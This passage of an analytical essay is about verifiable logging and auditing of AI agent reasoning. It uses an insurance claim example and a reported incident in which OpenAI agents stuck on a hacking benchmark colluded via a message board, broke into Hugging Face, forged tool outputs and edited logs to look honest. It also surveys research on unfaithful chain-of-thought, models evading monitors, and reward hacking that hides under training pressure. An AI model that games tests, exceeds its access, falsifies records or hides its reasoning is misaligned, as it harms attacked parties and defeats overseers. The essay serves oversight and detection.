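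Sharif's August draft also gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act applies in full. By then an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

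Even then, the logging duties probably won't cover the kitchen floor claim. For insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, not claims for water damage.

The policyholder may have a stronger case under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. But the insurer could write that explanation in June, because the GDPR doesn't require the insurer to have committed to its reasons in March.

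## Records that are false when they are logged

Suppose the insurer installs a program that rewrites embarrassing sentences before the recorder hashes them. On 3 March the agent discounts the plumber's report, and the program replaces step 5 with a claim that the agent asked for a signed copy and got no reply. The recorder commits to the new text, the log returns a receipt, and the witnesses sign a tree head that covers the entry. In June the ombudsman finds that the text matches its commitment, the date is right and the session has no gaps, even though the agent never wrote that version of step 5.

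A log preserves whatever the recorder submits, so it protects a false entry from later changes just as well as a true one. The receipt may make the false entry more convincing.

An agent can also falsify its own record if it controls something the recorder relies on. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, during their attack on Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to hack a program through a specified weakness. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found a place to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 of them used it, and about 700 joined the attack.

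The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the belief gave them a reason to want transcripts that looked honest.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined these transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

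The researchers' final dataset had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers caught their reading agents overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between datasets, and couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

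At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false tool-call entries. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its reasoning that the actual output hadn't come back. All the false entries the researchers found were small tests like this one and easy to spot. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed several cases they found in other ways, and a more skilful forgery might leave no sign in the transcript.

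The raw reasoning helped expose the false entries, because an agent would falsify a tool result and then write openly in its reasoning that it had done so. The researchers also searched for agents that manipulated their own chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. An operator that logged only the tool calls would have kept the false entries and lost some of the best evidence against them.

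### Edits, times and assurances

An outside log would have solved several of the investigators' problems, including the possibility that records had been edited later. Many agents wanted to remove entries that showed them cheating, and some edited the log files they could reach. Those edits didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. Wijk and colleagues found no successful edit of an existing transcript entry but couldn't rule one out, partly because agents got further into OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July, after the period under investigation.

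If OpenAI had recorded a hash of each entry in an outside log in July, the researchers could have recomputed the hashes in August and compared them with the recorded ones. The result wouldn't have depended on how well an agent had hidden its edit or on a language model noticing it.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They had only an approximate start and end, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore looked for clock readings that happened to appear in the transcripts, for example in the output of a command that prints the date, and assumed that the steps between two readings were evenly spaced.

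To test this method, they hid known clock readings and estimated each from its neighbours, about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy because clock readings tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had a close neighbour.

Such errors matter when working out who did something first. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board. The researchers think that the time or the order of the transcript was wrong, or that it wasn't tampering at all. The clock readings were also mostly tool results, the kind of entry that some agents had learned to falsify. Committing to each action separately would have fixed the order of each agent's entries and given every action a latest possible time from a source outside OpenAI.

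The researchers also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no original to compare with. Commitments from July would have made the assurance unnecessary for everything the recorder had submitted. OpenAI also allowed the researchers to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so their report paraphrases many others. With a commitment to each step, OpenAI could have opened those thirty and let any reader check them, though readers would still have had to trust the paraphrases.

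A log would also have made it easier to judge OpenAI's selection of transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that this set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. With a log of every session, the researchers would have known from the first day how many sessions existed, and they could have drawn their own random sample.

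### Missing parts

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. In some cases the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it worked, had reset, which wiped the most recent entries and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. Other transcripts seem to end early.

To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For six others they found only the agent, and for the last one they found neither. Two of the messages came from an agent that had been reset. In its reasoning, it remarked on messages it had written but didn't remember sending.

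The researchers concluded that their dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the second figure could be as low as about 87%. The method also works only for agents that wrote on the board. If an agent joined the attack without posting, its transcript could be missing and no message on the board would reveal that.

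With numbered log entries, the researchers could have replaced this estimate with a count. If a session had 4,000 commitments in the log and its transcript stopped at entry 3,700, they would have known that 300 entries were missing. They could not have recovered the missing text from the log, which would have held only hashes.

The recorder also needs to keep its counter outside the container so that the numbering continues after a reset. If the counter is inside, a reset returns it to 3,700 along with the agent's memory, and the recorder then tries to log a second entry 3,701. A log that allows one entry per slot would reject it.

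### What the model read and what the tool did

A log would not have changed the false entries in the 96 transcripts. The recorder would have committed to "SPOOFTEST" on receiving it, and the hash would have matched in August.

Such an entry accurately records what the model read, even though it misreports what the command did. The forgery didn't let agents see any output that was missing from the transcript, so the model did read "SPOOFTEST". A log format should have separate entries for the text that went into the model and for what the tool itself recorded. An auditor could then compare the two, and wouldn't mistake the model's input for evidence of what the command did.

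The investigators and OpenAI don't quite agree on what the tampering achieved. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read logs other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing different attempts. If OpenAI had committed to both sets of logs in July, an auditor could at least compare the original versions, though the hashes wouldn't show which one was right where they differed.

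### Where the recorder sits

The transcripts contained false entries even though the investigators found no sign that agents had edited them afterwards. The agents apparently couldn't reach the recorder, but they did have access to some of the tool results before it received them. A recorder therefore has to be out of the agents' reach and also capture each event before it passes through anything they control.

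When the insurer's agent fetches the plumber's report, for example, four things happen:

1. The model's server generates a request for the report.
2. Software on the agent's machine passes the request to the insurer's document store.
3. The document store sends the report back.
4. The software on the agent's machine gives the report to the model as new input.

An agent that controls the software between the document store and the model's server can change the report between the third event and the fourth. A recorder on the model's server would log the changed version, while a recorder at the document store would log the original.

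| Where the recorder sits | What it can capture | How a false entry could still get in |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's container | Whatever the software there reports | The agent edits the files or the reports |
| On the model's server | The model's exact output and input | The tool software supplies a false result |
| On the machine that hosts the container | Programs that run and files that change | The agent breaks out of the container |
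| At a network gateway | Traffic to other machines, if the gateway can decrypt it | Somebody takes over the gateway |
| At the service that the agent calls | The requests received and the answers sent | The service itself records something false |

If the insurer runs all five recorders, they protect the insurer from its agent but don't protect the policyholder from the insurer. The program that rewrites step 5 could change the step before it reaches any of them. Hardware attestation could let the policyholder verify that the recorder runs the agreed software, but that software would still accept a rewritten step.

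After the incident, OpenAI announced more sensors on its host machines to detect behavior such as agents giving themselves extra privileges. It is also setting up shared monitoring of networks and account permissions across its research systems. OpenAI wants these measures to catch attacks, but they would also produce records that an agent confined to its container can't write. OpenAI warns that models may attack the control systems themselves, so an outside log should also hold commitments to the sensors' records.

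### A record from the other side

When a tool belongs to another organisation, that organisation can keep its own record of each call. Hugging Face, for example, could investigate an attack on it before it knew who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later account in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs that an agent had left in a code sandbox, and matched actions with its own platform's logs.

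OpenAI and Hugging Face then found that their evidence matched in several places. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. The two companies had collected this evidence separately, so the matches were a good reason to think they were investigating the same attack.

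These matches provide little evidence about any single entry in a transcript. The command that should have printed "REAL" ran on the agent's own machine, so Hugging Face would have had no record of it. The only other record of a command like this would come from a sensor on the machine that ran it.

A second record is also less useful if the same intruder can reach both. The agents had gained full control of at least one Hugging Face machine, and by 19 July they had done the same inside OpenAI. An intruder with that access could in principle make two false records agree, so both sides need to send out commitments as they write their records.

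In the kitchen floor case, a second record of the plumber's report would have to come from the plumber, for instance as a receipt that his website and the agent both signed. A record from the insurer's document store would not be independent of the insurer.

### Could the model have written this?

If the ombudsman can't get a second record of the reasoning from a model provider, she can still check whether the committed text is a plausible output of the model that the insurer says it used, though this is a weaker test. Methods for checking whether a given model produced a given output are called inference verification.

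With the model's weights and the original input, the ombudsman can run the model over the committed text and measure the probability it assigns to each token. Suppose the rewritten step 5 has 15 tokens. If the model typically gives its own tokens a probability of 1 in 2, but gives these only 1 in 10, the new step is about 30 billion times less likely than a typical step of the same length. That would be strong grounds for suspicion. If the insurer had changed only one word, the test would probably miss it, because honest text contains unlikely words too. The test could also fail if the insurer had the same model write the replacement.

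TOPLOC, a method from 2025, uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of activations from the end of the model, and the checker runs the model again to see whether its activations match the fingerprint. The checker therefore needs hardware that can run the whole model.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, propose a method that avoids rerunning the model:

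1. The provider runs the model and keeps the activations.
2. It treats them as the values of polynomials at fixed points, commits to the polynomials, and arranges the commitments in a tree. The customer receives the answer and the root.
3. The checker then chooses which layers and points to examine.
4. The provider reveals the numbers at those points, each with a proof that it fits the commitment.
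5. The checker recomputes some of the numbers from the model's weights and the committed inputs, allowing for small rounding errors.

The proofs use a fact from school algebra. A polynomial *f* has the value *y* at the point ω exactly when *f*(*X*) − *y* is divisible by *X* − ω:

*f*(*X*) − *y* = *q*(*X*) · (*X* − ω)

For example, if *f* is *X*² + 1, its value at *X* = 2 is 5, and *f* − 5 equals (*X* + 2)(*X* − 2). To claim a value of 6, the provider would have to divide *X*² − 5 by *X* − 2, which leaves a remainder. The provider sends a commitment to the quotient *q*, and the checker tests the equation at a secret point without learning *f* or the secret point. The secret point is hidden in public parameters that a trusted party creates beforehand. If that party gives the secret to the provider, the provider can forge proofs.

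Baser and colleagues use polynomials with several variables because they are faster to compute for the grids of numbers inside a language model. In one test, arranging 4,096 numbers in two dimensions instead of one cut the computation time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

The method checks only a sample. Suppose the checker examines a particular layer with probability *p*, a fraction ρ of that layer's checkable numbers are wrong, and she tests *k* of them at random. Apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography, the false run passes with a probability of at most

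1 − *p*[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

If she examines the layer half the time, 1% of its numbers are wrong and she tests 300 of them, her chance of missing the errors is at most 52%. She can concentrate her limited checks on the layers that affect the output most, but, as with the sampling of records, she has to choose some of them at random after receiving the root.

Baser and colleagues compared their method with TOPLOC, zkLLM and SVIP, which trains a small model to recognise altered outputs. They ran LLaMA2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor, and it took about ten seconds to produce an answer.

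| Method | Tested attacks detected | Extra time for the provider | Time to check | Graphics memory the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 100% | 803 seconds | 3.95 seconds | None |
| TensorCommitments | 96.02% | 0.099 seconds | 0.012 seconds | None |
| TOPLOC | 82.59% | 0.141 seconds | 0.081 seconds | 71 gigabytes |
| SVIP | 67% | 0.002 seconds | 0.006 seconds | 1.4 gigabytes |

If each of the insurer's 3,000 daily claims took one run of this size, zkLLM would keep 28 servers running around the clock, while TensorCommitments would add about five minutes of work a day in total. On three newer open-weight models, TensorCommitments detected between 94.86% and 96.34% of the attacks.

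The detection rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. TensorCommitments and TOPLOC did about equally well on the attacks from the TOPLOC paper, but TensorCommitments did better when Baser and colleagues added random noise inside the model or tampered with the prompt. A provider might commit these frauds against a customer, for instance to save money by using a cheaper model, but they differ from an insurer's rewriting of step 5.

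A model can process any text, including the rewritten step, and produce genuine activations. Only the choice of words can reveal the forgery, so the checker also has to confirm that the model would have chosen each word. Baser and colleagues define correctness for a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Many agents choose their words partly at random, so the ombudsman would also need the random seed from 3 March. The insurer could also try many seeds until the model wrote a step 5 that the insurer liked. Baser and colleagues caution that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance".

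The checker also needs the model's weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models. Even the investigators at OpenAI couldn't have run this check on most of their transcripts. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't query because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

### Why this doesn't validate tool results

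All these methods take the model's input as given, including tool results. Suppose that, before the agent reads the plumber's report, somebody replaces it with a version that mentions years of seepage. The model concludes that the leak was slow and refuses the claim. Every number in its layers is computed correctly and the refusal is a genuine output of the right model, so even zkLLM, which detected every attack in the comparison, would accept it.

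The false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts would pass in the same way.

An auditor can check some tool results by repeating the call. If the log contains commitments to the command and to every file it used, she can run the command again and see whether it prints "REAL". This works only for tools that always return the same result for the same input. She can't repeat a search of the plumber's inbox as it was on 3 March, but she can ask him for his own copy of the report.

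## Whether the written reasoning explains the action

Suppose the checks have shown that nobody has changed the record since 3 March, the date is right, no entries are missing, and the model wrote all six steps. The ombudsman still doesn't know why the agent refused the claim. Step 5 suggests that the plumber's missing signature was the deciding factor. But the policyholder's postcode was also in the claim file, and the agent may have refused because of that without mentioning it.

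### Three claims about step 5

"The agent refused because the report was unsigned" combines three claims:

- The model wrote step 5.
- Step 5 influenced the refusal, so the agent might have paid if it had written something else there.
- Step 5 states the consideration that decided the claim.

A log supports only the claim that the model wrote the step, and only if the recorder is honest. Researchers need experiments to test whether the step influenced the answer and whether the text states the deciding consideration. For the first, they delete or change the step and let the model continue. For the second, they change a detail in the input, such as the postcode, and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions that detail.

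A step can influence the answer without explaining it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes models that use the text as working space for a calculation the words don't describe. Deleting step 5 might then change the decision even though the signature played no part in the decision. A model can also justify an answer it has already settled on, or hide information in its choice of words. The paper recommends a set of tests because no single test catches all of these problems.

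### Hints that models don't mention

The best-known experiments are in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, whose results Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the ombudsman shouldn't take a long, detailed record as a sign of candour.

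Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so any single figure is rough.

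One of Young's results supports logging the reasoning as well as the letter. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the agent behaved like these models, the policyholder would be more likely to find the real reason in the record than in the refusal letter.

### When the task needs written steps

These hints gave the answer away, so a model could use them without working anything out and had little need to write about them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested hints that were hard to use.

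METR took maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added one of 131 clues to each. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to count the phrase's 54 characters first. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model had at most a 1% chance of solving it without any. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of solving it.

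METR then tested whether OpenAI's o3 model, without knowing about the clue, could tell from the problem, the reasoning and the answer whether a model had used it. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even with the easiest clues, which models often failed to mention.

That result is impressive, but reasoning about insurance claims is harder to judge. A correct answer to a hard maths problem is suspicious if it comes without a derivation, whereas six plausible steps can lead to either decision on a claim for a kitchen floor. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

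A detector with METR's error rates would also raise many false alarms. If a hidden factor decided 1% of the insurer's 3,000 daily claims, the detector would catch nearly all 30 but wrongly flag about 113 others, so roughly four out of five flagged claims would be flagged in error.

### A factor that needs no working out

A medical experiment comes closer to the kitchen floor. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave open-weight models hard tasks that included diagnosing patients from symptoms, laboratory values and personal characteristics. They ran each case with and without one of the patient's attributes. If *p*₁ is the share of runs that reach a given answer with the attribute and *p*₀ the share without it, then at least a fraction

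*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the answers reached with the attribute depended on it. This assumes that adding the attribute doesn't make the model reach the answer more often for other reasons.

Suppose the agent refuses the kitchen floor claim in 60 of 100 runs with the postcode in the file, and in 40 of 100 without it. Then *R* is 20/60, so the postcode influenced at least a third of the 60 refusals. If its influence appears in fewer than a third of those 60 records, it is missing from the written reasoning for some refusals it affected.

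Bürger and colleagues looked at correct diagnoses that the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of them, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence.

This is consistent with METR's result. In METR's experiment, the model needed written steps to use the clue. In the medical cases, it needed them to reach a diagnosis, but the patient's sex could change that diagnosis without a separate step. Similarly, the agent might need to write about the staining and the plumber's report to reach any decision, while the postcode could change the outcome of a close case without a separate step. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become reliable when the factor itself takes enough steps to process, but that is still a hypothesis.

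Their method also can't identify which of the 60 refusals depended on the postcode. It could show that the agent is biased without showing that it was biased against this policyholder.

### A bad argument in plain sight

Even when a record contains everything relevant, a reader can misjudge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models review another model's analyses of possible security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution. Its verdict exactly matched the human one for 42% of the analyses in the main test, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, all three jurors accepted an explanation of a memory error that a human expert rejected as technically impossible.

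Li and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a particular behaviour from the record. In another of their experiments, a monitor correctly detected whether a hint had changed an answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success was not evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

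Faithfulness and monitorability can change with each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that the company's new flagship model was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors. Much of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. In several tests, the gap nearly disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

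In two tests, the gap between the written reasoning and what influenced the answer didn't close. One test used health questions to which OpenAI had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, which is almost exactly the postcode problem. However, Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

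Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then correctly answered a question about a historical figure. A log would have preserved that description accurately without showing how Astra reached its answer.

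OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is more reassuring about Astra's conduct than about its records, because monitorability also fell in tests without such instructions. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. The danger may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, but a kitchen floor claim is probably one of them.

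According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind finds its new Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible.

### Reasoning without text

In an ordinary language model, each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A calculation too long for one pass has to continue in the next tokens, so the model usually leaves some written record of it. A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one, which lets it do more of the calculation without writing it out.

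Astra reportedly uses this design in part of its network. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the design. The company says it is quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

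Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping on Ouro, a family of small open models in which the user can set the number of loops. They gave the models hints and told them not to mention the hints. On logic questions, the smaller model's monitorability score fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight, and on science questions from 40.8% to 23.6%. But five of the eight tasks showed little change, and looped models were not systematically worse than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. More loops can therefore make a record less informative, but the ombudsman can't judge how much to trust a record from the model's design alone.

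Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks it can handle this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. If the insurer's agent could settle claims without written reasoning, its complete and authentic record might contain only "Refuse the claim." The recorder could also commit to the model's internal numbers, but nobody can yet reliably read a reason for refusing a claim from them.

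### False confidence

Critics can argue that these logs make a misleading text more persuasive. The ombudsman, who might have questioned step 5 without a log, now sees a matching hash, a receipt and the signatures of several witnesses, and the insurer can tell the policyholder that it has "cryptographic proof" of why the agent refused. If the postcode decided the claim, the log has made a false explanation look verified.

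Experts tend to trust written reasoning too much. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did. If researchers make this mistake, claims managers and courts probably will too.

Better reporting would help. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who draws a conclusion from a model's reasoning should list which links in the argument the evidence supports and which they only assume. For example, the ombudsman could write that the evidence supports the claim that the model wrote step 5 before the letter went out, but that nobody has tested whether step 5 affected what the model did.

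The reply to the critics is that even unfaithful reasoning is useful evidence if the insurer can't revise it to fit the outcome. The insurer committed to step 5 in March, so it can't change the reason recorded there, and she can check what that reason implies. If the agent really gave the photographs more weight because the report was unsigned, it should have been more likely to pay if the report had been signed.

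Researchers use a similar idea to measure faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adopts a method in which a second model sees the first model's answer and reasoning, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question. The more the reasoning improves the prediction, the more faithful it is. The ombudsman could show a reader the six steps, ask them to predict what the agent would do if the report were signed, and run the agent many times on that version of the claim. If the signature makes no difference to the refusal rate, step 5 was probably not the deciding reason. She would need the same model and instructions, and the provider may have retired the model by June.

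Without a commitment, the insurer could run these tests itself in June and submit whichever reason passed. But if nobody tests the reason, the critics are right, and the log mainly helps the insurer.

### What many records can show together

A set of records can reveal a contradiction that no single record contains. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, researchers separately asked models whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, without planting hints in the questions. The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of the question pairs unfaithfully, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 5.3% unfaithfully.

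The insurer's log could reveal something similar. Suppose it contains 2,000 claims in which the photographs suggest a slow leak and an unsigned plumber's report suggests a sudden one. Half come from postcodes that a scoring program has flagged as risky. The agent refuses 45% of the claims from flagged postcodes and 30% of the others. Whenever it refuses, it writes that the report has no signature. When it pays, it often writes that the plumber saw the joint in person, so his report counts for more than the photographs. Both reasons are sensible, but the agent seems to choose between them partly by postcode.

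Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large in 2,000 claims. If the postcode caused the gap, the earlier formula gives *R* = 15/45, so the postcode influenced at least a third of the refusals in the flagged areas.

The ombudsman wouldn't have to open all 2,000 records. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real gap, she would need about 160 from each group. To detect a gap of 45% against 40%, she would need about 1,500 from each.

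She could compare refusal rates without reasoning records, but the records help her find claims in which the agent faced the same conflict of evidence and check whether it applied its stated reason consistently. The insurer will eventually learn what she is looking for. Without commitments, it could then add blurred photographs to the recorded reasons for refusals in flagged areas, or delete claims from other areas that it paid despite an unsigned report. She also needs a complete log and random samples, and the commitments must cover the postcodes and decisions as well as the reasoning.

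A gap in past claims may have a cause other than the postcode. Houses in the flagged areas may have older pipes, so more of their leaks may really be slow. To test this, she can run the agent on the same claims with only the postcodes swapped. If the refusals change with the postcodes, the age of the pipes can't be the whole explanation. That would be strong evidence that the agent is biased and a good reason to reopen the policyholder's claim, though it wouldn't prove that the postcode decided it.

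### When the model knows about the log

A log can affect what a model writes only if the model's instructions, training or surroundings reveal that the log exists. OpenAI found that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. In the Hugging Face attack, however, the investigators found no agent that had manipulated its reasoning to fool the scorer it expected.

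Both cases involved monitors, and a model may react less to a hash that nobody may ever ask to open. Still, the insurer doesn't need to mention the log in the agent's instructions.

The insurer's own staff may have a larger effect. Once they know that an ombudsman could read the records, they might instruct the agent to keep its reasoning "professional" and never discuss neighbourhoods. A model with Astra's control over its reasoning could comply without changing its decisions. The recorder should therefore commit to the agent's full instructions as well as its reasoning, so that the ombudsman can later request them and check whether the insurer told the agent what to leave out.

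### Storing a record and training on it

A large collection of reasoning records is tempting training material. Training on the six steps changes the model, although storing them does not. Suppose the insurer searches its log for refusals that mention a bad neighbourhood, then trains the model with a penalty for mentioning one. The penalty applies to the text, so the model can avoid it by leaving out the neighbourhood while still refusing the same claims.

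In a 2025 study cited by Ezell and colleagues, Baker and colleagues observed this with reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating instead of doing the task. They found that strong pressure on the written reasoning, such as a penalty for reasoning about reward hacking, can lead models to hide undesirable behaviour. To the insurer, the log would then seem to show that the problem had gone away, and the ombudsman would have lost the records most likely to reveal it.

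It is safer to use the records to find the problem and then fix something other than the text. The insurer could remove postcodes from the claim files and check whether the gap in refusals disappears.

Not rewarding or penalising the written reasoning during training may not be enough to ensure that it explains the action. In Anthropic's hint experiments, when training for correct outcomes made models use hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, according to Young. Astra's control over its reasoning also grew during training, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. The insurer can create similar pressure without training, for instance by trying ten sets of instructions and keeping the one that produces the tidiest records.

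The log can't show what the insurer does with its own copies of the text, so a contract or regulation would have to forbid training on them. Outsiders could also compare a model's faithfulness before and after training. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish such scores with every major release. They found that no leading developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests.
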